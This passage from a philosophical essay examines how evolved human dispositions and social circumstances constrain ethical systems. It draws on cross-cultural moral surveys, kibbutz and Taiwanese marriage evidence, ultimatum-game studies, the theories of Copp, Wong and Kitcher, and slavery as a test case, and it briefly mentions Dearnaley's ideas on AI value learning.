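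Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the rules, but they had the impression that the rankings differ. Whether family or group came first varied between societies. Some societies demanded revenge almost regardless of the consequences, while others gave it up to keep the peace. David Wong, commenting on the study, mentions a disagreement within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right even against his father. Both men valued family and justice, so a survey of whether people value them, but not of how they rank them, would have recorded no difference.

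### The machine-read study of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words for keeping and for breaking each of the seven rules, such as "gallant" and "cowardly" for bravery, and counted how often these words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had indexed under ethics.

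| Rule | Hand coding, 60 societies | Computer, the same 60 | Computer, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Help group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocate | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Be brave (computer lists also include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Divide fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The middle columns show how rough the method is. Among the same 60 societies, the computer detected fairness in nearly four times as many as the human readers had. Alfano and colleagues examined the errors paragraph by paragraph. Human readers had found the family rule in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The computer flagged 579, 110 correctly and 469 wrongly. Alfano and colleagues argue that the true frequencies are still about the same in the new societies as in the old, because moral words are about equally common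 in both sets of paragraphs. That is reasonable, but it means that the larger study's findings rest mostly on evidence from the smaller one.

Counting words also doesn't distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score, so the second study could not repeat the most striking result of the first. When Alfano and colleagues read a selection of passages themselves, they found some that were awkward for the theory. An ethnographer of the !Kung San in southern Africa reported that they attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Other passages describe people who admire a daring thief, among them Bedouin, Greek shepherds and Pashtuns. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between two of the seven rules, with courage outweighing property. This explains the admiration for thieves well but the !Kung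 case poorly, and if every exception can count as a conflict between rules, it is hard to see what evidence would refute the theory.

Both studies share the weaknesses of their archive. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, lists some that affect such research generally, including systematically missing data and samples that do not represent the world's cultures. Alfano and colleagues add that the archive describes whole societies and does not show how rich and poor, or men and women, differed within them. This matters most for the rule about respecting superiors, since an ethnographer who talked mainly with the chief may have recorded the chief's opinion rather than the whole society's.

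Coders who look for seven moral rules will also miss any that fall outside those seven. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether frameworks of supposedly universal morals cover the full range of concerns in non-Western societies, and starts from lists of acts that people believed the gods would punish. In his comment on the study of 60 societies, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere have moral rules about sex and the treatment of corpses, and he doubts that cooperation explains them. Curry and colleagues reply that disgust becomes a moral matter when it helps with a problem of cooperation, as when a carelessly handled corpse could infect the neighbours, but they admit that this still needs testing.

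### Children who grow up together

These surveys record which rules people profess, but not what happens when a society adopts a rule that goes against a disposition. The best evidence on that comes from two unusual ways of raising children.

People cannot see which genes they share with someone, so if they have evolved to avoid inbreeding, they must rely on some other sign of kinship. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood lose sexual interest in each other. They are usually brothers and sisters. If he was right, unrelated children who grow up together should also lose interest in each other, although they have no biological reason to avoid each other.

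On Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), children of about the same age used to live together in small groups from infancy. Nobody forbade them to marry each other later. In a study published in 1971, Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same childhood group. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

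The figure does not prove that the young people felt an aversion, because the groups were small and most of their members met many other possible partners during military service. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai, who interviewed 60 adults raised on kibbutzim for a 2009 article, heard a good deal about attraction to members of the group and little about aversion. They thought the group's close-knit life had kept people from acting on that attraction.

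Evidence from Taiwan removes part of this doubt, because the couples there did marry. Until the first half of the twentieth century, many poor families gave an infant daughter to another family, which raised her and later married her to their son. Anthropologists call this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the bride joined her husband's family as a young adult. Parents in the same villages arranged both kinds. Arthur Wolf, in *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995), compared them using household registers for some 14,000 women. Women who had joined their future husband's family in the first years of life had roughly 40 per cent fewer children than women in major marriages, and they divorced about three times as often.

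Wolf found that the effect was weaker the older a girl had been when she arrived, as Westermarck's hypothesis predicts. A critic could reply that adopted girls were poorer or less well treated, and that this harmed their health and their marriages, but ill-treatment alone does not easily explain why the effect varied with age at arrival.

The Taiwanese case tests an ethical system against the disposition and shows both the disposition's strength and its limits. Most of the couples had children, and the custom lasted for generations because it suited the parents, who avoided the expense of a bride and gained a daughter-in-law they had trained themselves. The couples were worse off, and minor marriage declined quickly once young people earned their own wages and could refuse. A society can keep up a custom as long as the members who dislike it cannot refuse.

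Condemning other people's incest goes further than losing interest in someone oneself. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2003 that the longer people had lived with an opposite-sex sibling while growing up, the more wrong they thought sibling incest by third parties, even after controlling for actual relatedness. Yet kibbutz members saw nothing wrong in a marriage between two people from the same childhood group. The disposition seems to support a moral rule where one exists, but it doesn't always produce one. It may not even be strong enough everywhere to prevent a custom of sibling marriage. About a sixth of the marriages in census returns from Roman Egypt are between brother and sister, although the historian Sabine Huebner has argued that many of the husbands were adopted sons.

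### Why the kibbutzim gave up the children's houses

The arrangement that Shepher studied also tested how far parents will let a community raise their children. From the 1920s, most kibbutzim put children in a children's house soon after birth, where trained caregivers looked after them. The children visited their parents for a few hours in the late afternoon, then slept in the children's house with a watchwoman on duty. The founders wanted to free women from housework and to bring up children who felt at home in the whole community. They also had practical reasons, because housing was scarce and the settlements were often in danger.

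The members had joined by choice and many believed strongly in the system, but parents, and mothers in particular, kept asking to have their children at home at night. Some kibbutzim gave in early, and the change spread in the 1970s and 1980s. By the end of the 1990s, no kibbutz had communal sleeping. In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher attributed the pressure to an evolved bond between mothers and young children.

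Some evidence suggests that the nights were hard on the children too. In 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported on 48 kibbutz infants who had similar care during the day. Of those who slept at home, 80 per cent were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept in the children's house. Securely attached infants, roughly, sought comfort from their mothers after a short separation and calmed down when they got it. The sample is small, but the comparison separates the effect of the nights from that of communal care as a whole.

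Other changes could have ended the system even if evolved psychology played no part. As the kibbutzim grew richer, they could afford apartments with a bedroom for the children. The threat of attack receded in many places, belief in collective life weakened, and psychologists began to tell parents that infants need them at night. These changes probably explain the timing, but they explain less well why the demand kept coming up while the founders' ideals were still strong. Parents also kept sending their children to the children's houses by day, so they had not turned against communal upbringing in general.

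Parents on the kibbutzim accepted a great deal of shared care, and committed volunteers kept up even the separation at night for two generations. People elsewhere have put up with worse. In eighteenth-century Paris, most families sent their newborns to wet nurses in the country, where many of the babies died. The kibbutzim therefore offer a designer of ethical systems the fairly narrow lesson that a rule separating parents from small children at night needs strong belief or hard circumstances to support it, and that parents will probably abandon it when they can.

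### Whether anyone can test the evolutionary explanations

Evolutionary explanations are much easier to think of than to test, as Dearnaley concedes about the whole field of evolutionary psychology. He expects that some of its untested hypotheses are nonsense and suspects that some are politically motivated. He defends the field only as the best source currently available.

The Indian ban on killing cows shows why a plausible story about a norm's effects is weak evidence of what those effects are. Smith and Kurzban cite the ban as a harmful norm, because the cows overgraze the land while people starve. The anthropologist Marvin Harris had earlier explained it as useful, because it stops hungry farmers from eating the animals they will need for ploughing. Both stories are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that the ban exists.

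Pölzler examines the usual evidence for the view that moral judgement is an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because it helped our ancestors to reproduce. A universal trait need not be an adaptation, so this view does not follow from the claim that everyone makes moral judgements. Nearly everyone wears clothes, which people can easily invent wherever it is cold, and everyone has a navel, which is only a by-product of the umbilical cord. Small children are also said to tell moral rules from conventions before anyone could have taught them to, but this ability could be a by-product of general intelligence or of the emotions. Nor does a trait's absence in some people show that it is not an adaptation. Calluses are an adaptation that protects the skin, yet people whose hands meet no friction never develop them.

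Semi-realism does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because people resent cheats whether moral condemnation is an adaptation or a by-product. A designer has to know whether a disposition is widespread and whether it persists when people grow up under different arrangements. The Taiwanese and kibbutz evidence bears on this directly, without relying on evolutionary theory. The evolutionary hypothesis was useful because it helped Wolf and Shepher decide where to look. A theory that traced incest avoidance only to the teaching of taboos would have given no reason to expect trouble in marriages that everybody approved of.

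Semi-realists need a stronger claim than some defenders of evolved morality do. Pölzler distinguishes the claim that people evolved a capacity to make moral judgements from the claim that they evolved a tendency to make particular ones. Richard Joyce holds the first claim, which is weaker. Jesse Prinz objected that societies have approved of headhunting, cannibalism and slavery. Pölzler replies that this doesn't count against Joyce's claim, because people who approve of headhunting are still making a moral judgement. But the objection is a problem for semi-realists, who think that human psychology limits what a moral code can contain. Part of the answer is that headhunters usually took the heads of outsiders and punished murder within their own group, which suggests that the limits protect some people much better than others.

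### Tribalism, dominance and the reach of moral concern

One participant in a LessWrong discussion objected to Dearnaley that evolved human values include loyalty to one's own tribe and a liking for power, and that equal concern for all people is a late and strange development, so anyone who derives values from evolutionary psychology will end up with tribalism. Dearnaley replied that in a world of nuclear weapons people have good reason to count the whole species, and their pets, as the tribe. The critic answered that technologically advanced tribes were destroying each other at that moment.

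Dearnaley explains in reply why people would be better off with a larger tribe, but does not show that they can feel part of one. Even a designer who does not count tribalism among a society's goals has to know how strong it is, because a code of universal rights would not work if people could not help despising foreigners.

Evolution seems to have left people with opposing dispositions toward dominance. In another comment on the 60 societies, the economist Herbert Gintis argues that once early humans had weapons, any man could kill another who was asleep, so strong individuals could no longer rule by force alone. Groups began to choose persuasive leaders and keep them in check. This is a conjecture about events that left little trace, but it fits the familiar fact that people both seek rank and resent bullies. An ethical system will have to cope with both dispositions, because rulers whom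 nobody can remove will face resentment, and communities that abolish rank will have to keep new leaders from taking over.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue against writers they call evoconservatives, who claim that humans evolved to be tribal, caring about their own group, and that ambitious plans for universal concern are therefore bound to fail. Buchanan and Powell point out that much of what this view implies is impossible has already happened. Countries have abolished slavery, recognised human rights that do not depend on group membership, and passed laws against cruelty to animals that can give nothing in return.

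They explain this by suggesting that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, like calluses. For our ancestors, strangers could bring disease, violence and competition for food. They would have benefited from being wary when they saw signs of these dangers and more open when they didn't. If people now grow up with good medicine, reliable police and enough to eat, they can extend their concern without overcoming their nature. The same theory predicts that moral progress is fragile. A war or an epidemic may bring this hostility back, and so may a politician who merely persuades people that foreigners carry disease.

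Some evidence suggests that the reach of moral concern varies with conditions. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist moral values were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Folklore is an indirect measure of what people valued, and he presents his evidence that trade caused the difference as tentative. But there would be no such pattern if people were equally tribal everywhere.

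An evoconservative can answer that universal concern is shallow. Most rich countries spend well under one per cent of their national income on foreign aid, and few of their citizens think they should give a stranger's child what they give their own. This is true, but it counts against the ideal of loving everyone equally, and Buchanan and Powell defend a less demanding one. A person can believe that nobody may torture or enslave a foreigner and still spend nearly all her money on her family. Rights of this kind mostly require people to refrain from doing things, which is a much smaller sacrifice than equal love would be.

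If the theory is right, the limits on ethical systems are partly within a society's control. A code that includes strangers may fail in a country where people are frightened and hungry, but work there fifty years later if they have become safer and better fed. Someone designing an ethical system could therefore begin by making people safer. But safety depends on courts, trade and public health, which require some trust between strangers, so a society with little safety or trust may make slow progress.

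### How tight the limits are

Evolved psychology rules out few ethical systems entirely. A system cannot work if it requires most parents to be indifferent to their own children, or most people to keep helping those who never help them. Hardly anyone proposes such a system except by following a single principle to its extreme, as with the machine that replaces people with ants. Ordinary disputes about how much freedom, equality, loyalty or piety a society should have fall well within these limits.

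The soft requirements are more useful, because designers can use them to estimate what burdens a rule is likely to impose and on whom. The evidence does not support precise predictions even about these burdens. It gave people in 1920 some reason to expect trouble with the children's houses, but nobody could have predicted that they would last about seventy years.

Slavery shows why psychology alone cannot settle which ethical systems are admissible. Enslaved people resented it everywhere and their owners had to spend heavily on force, yet slave-holding societies lasted for thousands of years. Their rules were psychologically possible, and the owners thought the system worth keeping because most of the burden fell on others. To call such a system inadmissible, a semi-realist has to count the slaves' misery as a harm to the society, which requires deciding who belongs to it.

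## What a society's needs and values add

A rule can work in one society and fail in another even if the people in both have the same evolved dispositions. A ban on revenge works where courts punish murderers, but without courts it takes away a family's only protection, its reputation for hitting back. Farmers who share an irrigation canal need rules about whose turn it is to draw water, while herders who follow the rain do not. A country that has promised its workers pensions cannot easily drop the promise once they have retired. A society's circumstances, economy, institutions and existing commitments are therefore a second source of requirements.

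### One game in 15 societies

Economists use the ultimatum game to observe people's sense of fairness. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money, and the proposer offers a share of it to another, the responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, but neither gets anything if the responder refuses. If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would take it. University students rarely play like this. Their most common offer is half, their average offer is between 40 and 45 per cent, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

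Students in different countries play the game in much the same way, so a team of anthropologists and economists took it to foragers, herders, gardeners and small farmers. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results for 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies. Each pair played once, without knowing each other's identity, and divided at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half.

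| People | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest gardens, each family largely on its own | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Hunting and gathering | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Forest gardens, each family largely on its own | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and small gardens | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and small gardens | 43% | 8 of 30 |
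| Orma, Kenya | Herding, livestock trade and some wage work | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardens and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting in large crews | 57% | 4 of 20 (the experimenter made up these offers) |

Offers of next to nothing were uncommon in every society, which suggests a limit on how selfish local customs can be. But responders differed as much as proposers did. Among the Tsimane, nearly half the offers were 30 per cent or less, and nobody refused any of them. So the anger that leads students to turn down a low offer is not automatic. People may resent getting less than local custom has taught them to expect.

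The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. In their villages a gift puts the receiver in debt, and the giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an awkward form, so people are wary of large gifts they didn't ask for. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to bring meat into camp unseen, and they share meat largely because they fear gossip and exclusion. They made low offers in the game and refused many. On Lamalera, a designated person cuts each whale into set shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, and most proposers there divided the stake equally.

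The Aché case is less convincing. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find and share out, and in the game nearly all of them offered 40 per cent or more. But the experimenter had explained the game to them by comparing it to dividing the fat of a hunted animal, so he may have prompted the resemblance.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gain from working with others outside the family, and by an index that combined market exchange with the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers. An earlier summary by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, used a simpler market ranking and put the figure at 68 per cent. The exact percentages don't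 mean much, because the fieldworkers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move.

Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or fair dealing may make trade possible, and Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell which. A person's own involvement in markets usually predicted little about how much they offered. Wage workers offered more than other people among the Orma, but not in six other groups. Tsimane who lived near the market town offered no more than those in remote villages, although offers varied from village to village. In one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar and Quichua intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25. The players seem to have followed the norms of their group more than lessons from their own trading.

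Later work supports the link with markets but leaves its cause uncertain. According to the review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, two projects covering 24 societies found more equal divisions where markets mattered more, even when the other player could not refuse. The review also cites evidence from 57 Ethiopian communities where customary rights tie people to their land, which makes it less likely that fair-minded people had simply moved to places with markets. However, *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* lists a study by David Tracer that found only weak support for the link. *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* cites a meta-analysis of 37 papers in which a country's score for individualism had no significant effect on offers, and notes that cultures differ in too many ways to isolate a cause easily.

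Zimbabwe offers a closer comparison, because people there had moved from one kind of village to another. In 1999 Abigail Barr ran the game in 14 villages founded by a government resettlement scheme and in six traditional villages nearby, from which most of the settlers had come. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* reanalyses her data. The resettled villagers offered 45 per cent on average, and the traditional villagers offered 41 per cent. If new circumstances caused the difference, their effect after 17 years was small. The settlers may also have been unusual people to begin with.

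A more basic criticism is that people in different societies can play by the same rules but understand the game differently. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* disputes the idea that such games work as "social thermometers" for comparing cultures. If an Aché player sees the game as sharing meat and an Au player sees it as giving a gift that creates obligations, their offers don't measure fairness on the same scale. This undermines any claim that one people is fairer than another, but not the semi-realist's more modest point that the same offer can seem decent in one place and suspicious in another. For example, a government expecting gratitude for large unconditional grants might instead cause anxiety in an Au village.

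### Copp and the needs of a society

A custom that fits local conditions may still be bad, because it may have spread by suiting whoever is strongest. A semi-realist needs a way to tell which local facts produce requirements, and three philosophers have proposed theories that could help.

David Copp set out his society-centred theory in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995). He starts from the needs of the society itself. A person needs food whether or not she wants it, and similarly a society needs to maintain its population, to keep its members cooperating without too much strife, and to live in peace with its neighbours. In the 1995 version, the society's values also count. A society's justified moral code is the one it would be rational for the society to choose because it best serves these needs and values. A moral claim is true if it corresponds to a rule in that code.

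Suppose a village lives by fishing and its catch is shrinking. A closed season would let the fish recover, so the village's justified code includes one, even if every fisherman believes people may fish whenever they like. A village with plentiful fish doesn't need this rule and would lose fishing days by adopting it. Copp's theory therefore makes moral truth relative to a society but not to its opinions, and he regards himself as a moral realist. A semi-realist can use his account of needs to criticise customs that nearly everyone in a society accepts.

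The theory yields one code for each society, unless several tie for first place. But one code may produce more harmony at home while another brings safer relations abroad, and the list of needs doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. If the needs give only a partial ordering of codes, there will be several that no other code beats. A semi-realist could accept Copp's list without claiming that any single code is best.

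A larger difficulty is that a society's needs differ from its members' needs. Persecuting a small minority might unite everybody else, and the society could still maintain its population and live in peace. Copp can reply that persecution is itself a failure of harmony, because the minority belongs to the society. That is often true, but it makes the objection to persecution weaker the smaller and more helpless the minority is. The need for peace with neighbours has the same weakness, since a powerful society has less to fear from weak neighbours than from strong ones.

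### Wong and the plurality of adequate moralities

David Wong comes closest of the three to semi-realism. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that morality has two functions, to make cooperation possible and to help individuals shape a worthwhile life. Human nature limits how a morality can perform these functions. People care about themselves as well as others, so they would stop helping under a morality that never rewarded help. An adequate morality must therefore include some norm of reciprocity. Such requirements rule out many moralities but still allow more than one.

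For example, one society may oblige children to take in their ageing parents, and another may tax everybody to pay for pensions and nurses. Both arrangements repay people who spent years caring for others. The first puts more weight on family ties and the second on the freedom of the young, but either can pass Wong's tests. A society that left its old people to beg would fail them, because those now raising children could expect nothing in return.

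Reciprocity alone would not exclude much injustice, since even a feudal lord gives his peasants something. Wong adds that a morality has to work largely through voluntary acceptance. If it places some people below others, it must justify their lower position to them without relying on falsehoods. He also thinks an adequate morality must help people live peacefully with those who disagree with them morally.

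Wong's theory relies heavily on the requirement of voluntary acceptance, which is hard to derive from the function of cooperation. Armies and plantations coordinate large numbers of people by threatening them. Wong can say that a system based on threats is not a morality at all, but a ruler may not care whether his system counts as one. Wong can also point out that threats use up resources, but then voluntary acceptance is only a soft requirement, which a ruler with enough resources can ignore. A semi-realist who wants it to be a hard requirement must admit to valuing it for its own sake.

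### Kitcher and the repair of altruism

Philip Kitcher argues in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that our ancestors were psychological altruists, able to adjust their own desires to what others wanted. But their altruism was patchy, and its failures led to quarrels that threatened the small bands they lived in. At least 50,000 years ago, people began to discuss and agree on rules about sharing food and restraining violence. Kitcher sees ethics as a social technology whose original function was to remedy failures of altruism. The remedies created new problems, which gave ethics new functions.

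A change in the rules is progressive if it makes the technology work better. Kitcher then defines a moral rule as true if it would survive in any sequence of progressive changes, however long. He offers honesty as a likely example, because people who communicate will always be tempted to deceive each other. Such rules are few and vague, so his theory could leave a society with many ways to fill in the details. Like Dearnaley's engineer, he begins with an "ought" that only tells people how to achieve something. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, compare this "ought" to the advice to use a Phillips screwdriver on a Phillips screw.

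Braddock and Rosenberg think that Kitcher dates the origin of ethics too late and gives it too few purposes. Long before 50,000 years ago, human children were dependent for many years and were born in quick succession, so adults had to cooperate in looking after them. Early speakers needed a norm of truth-telling for language to get started. Our ancestors also took more than a million years to get from the simple hand axe to an axe with a handle, and Braddock and Rosenberg suggest that small groups kept losing good ideas because they lacked rules that rewarded people for inventing and teaching. This history is as speculative as Kitcher's, since norms leave no physical remains and people could have taught their own relatives without any rule.

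If they are right, however, a society may have no single measure of moral progress. A society can keep specialists teaching by giving them high status and offerings of food. This preserves knowledge but creates a privileged rank whose members may grow indifferent to everyone else, which is a failure of altruism by Kitcher's standard. The same change can then be progress for one function and regress for another, and people will have to decide which function matters more.

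Their second criticism is that the conditions that make a moral rule useful keep changing. Physicists can hope to converge on one theory because the laws of nature stay the same. But if some new source of energy ended all scarcity, failures of altruism might hardly matter, and the rules against them would have no function. In a severe famine, two people who share the last food equally may both die when one could have lived. Moral rules might therefore cycle forever, and then there would be no moral truths of the kind Kitcher describes.

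In 1972 the anthropologist Colin Turnbull famously reported that the Ik of Uganda, whom he had lived among during a famine, had become so selfish that they let their own relatives starve. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* finds that later Ik players gave about as much as people elsewhere in a game in which one player alone decides how much to give another. Sharing had recovered along with the food supply, so a norm can lapse in bad times and return.

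The point about permanence is a bigger problem for Kitcher than for a semi-realist, who expects requirements to change with circumstances and makes no claim about the end of history. But a semi-realist can't share Kitcher's confidence that abolishing slavery was progress towards a lasting truth. Kitcher discusses John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who hesitated to write a bill of sale for a slave and became an abolitionist. Kitcher challenges realists to explain how Woolman could have detected a moral truth that thousands of his neighbours missed. He thinks Woolman was justified to the extent that sympathy for the slaves moved him, rather than anxiety about his own salvation. Braddock and Rosenberg reply that a realist can give the same explanation. If moral truths depend on everyone's interests, sympathy is a good way to discover them, because it makes people notice interests they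 had ignored.

### The slave-holding society

In a hypothetical country, a quarter of the people are slaves. The free population values honour, leisure and ancestral custom. Its farms depend on slave labour, its banks have accepted slaves as security for loans, and its courts enforce the contracts. If needs, institutions, commitments and values all produce requirements, slavery appears to be one of them, and the abolitionist's system is inadmissible. Governments have given weight to such commitments. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it granted the owners £20 million in compensation and gave the slaves nothing. A semi-realist has given up the realist's answer that the whole country is wrong, and must find some other fault.

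Slave-holders often relied on false beliefs. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright called slaves' desire to run away a disease, and many owners insisted that black people were naturally unfit for freedom. Values that rest on such errors lose their support when people learn the facts. But not every slave-holder needed to believe that slaves were inferior. The Roman jurist Florentinus defined slavery as subjection to another person's ownership "against nature", yet Romans continued to buy slaves. They would fail Wong's demand for an honest justification, since they could offer their slaves none, but an owner who felt no need to justify himself to a slave would not be troubled by that.

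A more promising reply is that the slaves have values too. Saying that "the society" values slavery leaves out a quarter of its people. Owners could answer that slaves are not members of the society. The sociologist Orlando Patterson found that slave-holding peoples commonly treated slaves as socially dead, without recognised ties to ancestors or kin. Spartan officials declared war each year on the helots, the subject population who farmed the Spartans' land, so that a Spartan could kill one without religious guilt.

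A semi-realist has a reason not to let the owners decide whether slavery is acceptable. Requirements are about what works for the people living under a system, and slavery controls the lives of slaves more completely than anyone else's. But counting the slaves may not be enough to rule slavery out. If a designer adds up satisfaction, a large and contented free population could outweigh a few miserable slaves. To exclude slavery reliably, the designer has to require that the system be tolerable for each group living under it, not only on average. That requirement is a moral commitment that doesn't follow from the facts about what people want.

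Evolved fairness is of limited help. The ultimatum game suggests that people's sense of a fair share depends partly on what they are used to, and a society can train its members to expect very little. Owners could also be scrupulously fair to each other.

Instability is an even weaker reason to reject slavery. Dearnaley's argument that a resentful underclass is dangerous in an age of weapons of mass destruction does not apply to Rome or Sparta. The revolt that began in 1791 in what is now Haiti ended slavery there, but few other slave revolts succeeded. Sparta held most of its helots for about three centuries, until a Theban army freed those in Messenia. And if slavery were bad only because it might collapse, better policing would make it less bad.

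### Slaves who do not object

The hardest case is a stable society whose slaves accept their position. Acceptance by itself is poor evidence of consent, because a frightened person would show it too. Many owners in the American South believed that their slaves were content, mistaking the lack of an alternative for consent. When Union armies came near during the Civil War, perhaps half a million slaves left for the Union lines.

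If slaves really prefer their position, their owners can let them leave without losing anything. If the owners refuse because they expect people to go, the slaves' acceptance of their position isn't real. Someone who is free to leave and has somewhere to go is not a slave, so a semi-realist can object to slavery in every case without first finding out how its victims feel.

But the test does not settle what to think of people who would stay even with the gates open, such as a caste of hereditary servants who remain because their parents brought them up to think service was their proper place. In a discussion with Herd about AI systems that want only to serve humans, Dearnaley says that the arrangement sounds like slavery but differs from it because the systems are "happy with their role". In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* he considers a human mind copied into a computer,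 and says that editing its motives to match other people's wishes would be "brainwashing them into slavery". He treats the cases differently because the copied human would have evolved drives of its own, whereas a designer can build an AI without any.

On that reasoning, the servants' upbringing is suspect because it suppresses wants that humans normally have. A semi-realist can look for signs of this, such as poor health, secret resentment, or children who leave as soon as they hear of another life. If there are none, and the servants still choose to stay when they know the alternatives, he has no grounds left to call the system inadmissible, though he can dislike it and raise his own children differently. A realist could still say that the servants deserve better than they want, and anyone who feels sure of that has found a real drawback to giving up realism.

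### Membership and disagreement

The slave case depends on how we decide who belongs to a society. Recognition by existing members is the worst criterion, since it lets owners exclude their slaves. Participation in a common economy would include slaves, and also foreign workers, who make up most of the population in some Gulf states. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* extends membership to all of humanity, partly because billions of people now trade with each other. But the people of North Sentinel Island trade with nobody and attack most visitors, and few would conclude that their lives don't matter. Counting everyone subject to the society's rules would protect slaves and foreign workers, but not a neighbouring people whose river the society poisons. Counting everyone affected by the rules would protect the neighbours too, though it could give most of the world a claim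 on a large country's energy policy.

A semi-realist may not need a single list of people to whom every moral rule applies. A rule about who votes in local elections can reasonably apply to fewer people than a rule against poisoning rivers. Anyone affected by a society's rules could be entitled not to suffer serious harm, and those who live under the rules could be entitled to a say in making them. Many people could accept this compromise, but it cannot be derived from biology or economics.

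Members also disagree. Dearnaley would count as human values only what the great majority share, and he says his definition doesn't address anything else. A critic in the comments answered that politics looks more like an even split on values that people can't satisfy individually. He added that shared genes produce different blood types, so they could also produce different ethical types. Dearnaley had left open what to do if two to four per cent of people had different values for genetic reasons.

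Staying silent on such disputes would still decide them, because the existing law would remain in force. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. They reversed the decision by a similar margin in 1971. Women, who made up half the adults, could not vote in either referendum. If enough women wanted the vote, a designer who consulted "Swiss values" in 1959 would have got one answer by asking only men and another by giving women equal weight.

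Needs offer some guidance, since people with opposed values still need food, safety and some way to settle disputes. A system that denies these to some of its members has a more serious fault than one that disappoints their hopes for the country. Separating what people want for themselves from what they want others to do also helps. A believer who cannot worship loses more than one who must put up with a neighbour's unbelief. A devout person may deny this because he thinks his neighbour's soul is at stake, and no account of needs will prove him wrong. Gerald Gaus instead asks which rules each side has reason to prefer to having no common rule.

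## Why the requirements leave many answers open

People who disagree about how much freedom a society should allow may still agree that a freer society and a more cohesive one are both better than civil war. Their shared judgements rank some pairs of options but not others, so they form what mathematicians call a partial ordering. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley describes our evolved moral intuitions as an approximate ordering of this kind. He expects them to offer little or nothing on subjects far from our ancestors' lives, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons.

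### Six outcomes and twelve rankings

Suppose a country has six possible futures. The best is a golden age of peace, plenty and fair dealing, and the worst is extinction. In the free future, people choose their own work and spouses, but many old people live alone. In the close-knit future, nobody is lonely, but parents choose their children's work. The corrupt future is the same as the close-knit one except that judges take bribes. In the unequal future, everyone is richer, and a few people are vastly richer than the rest.

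Leaving ties aside, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to rank the six futures from best to worst. Putting the golden age first and extinction last leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to arrange the others. Nearly everybody would also put the close-knit future above the corrupt one. Half of the 24 rankings do this, because swapping those two futures turns each ranking that does into one that doesn't. These few easy judgements exclude more than 98 per cent of the rankings, but the 12 that remain still conflict with one another.

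The 12 rankings have in common only the judgements that went into them and whatever follows from those judgements. For instance, some put the free future above the close-knit one, and others put it below. The same is true of the complete rankings compatible with any partial ordering. Suppose a partial ordering leaves A and B unranked. One can add the judgement that A is better without contradiction, because the ordering does not place B above A, either directly or through other options. One can keep adding judgements in this way until every pair is ranked, which gives a complete ranking with A above B. The same argument gives another with B above A. The compatible rankings therefore share exactly the original partial ordering.

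Dearnaley uses this idea to say what goals an AI should have. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each a number, and he would accept any utility function that agrees with the partial ordering. A semi-realist could also use the idea to say which moral claims are correct, as in the following reconstruction, which goes beyond his essay. A moral comparison is settled if every ranking compatible with the partial ordering agrees on it, and open if they disagree. "A close-knit society is better with honest judges than with corrupt ones" is then settled. "A free society is better than a close-knit one" is open, as is the opposite claim, so the requirements don't support asserting either as a fact about human values.

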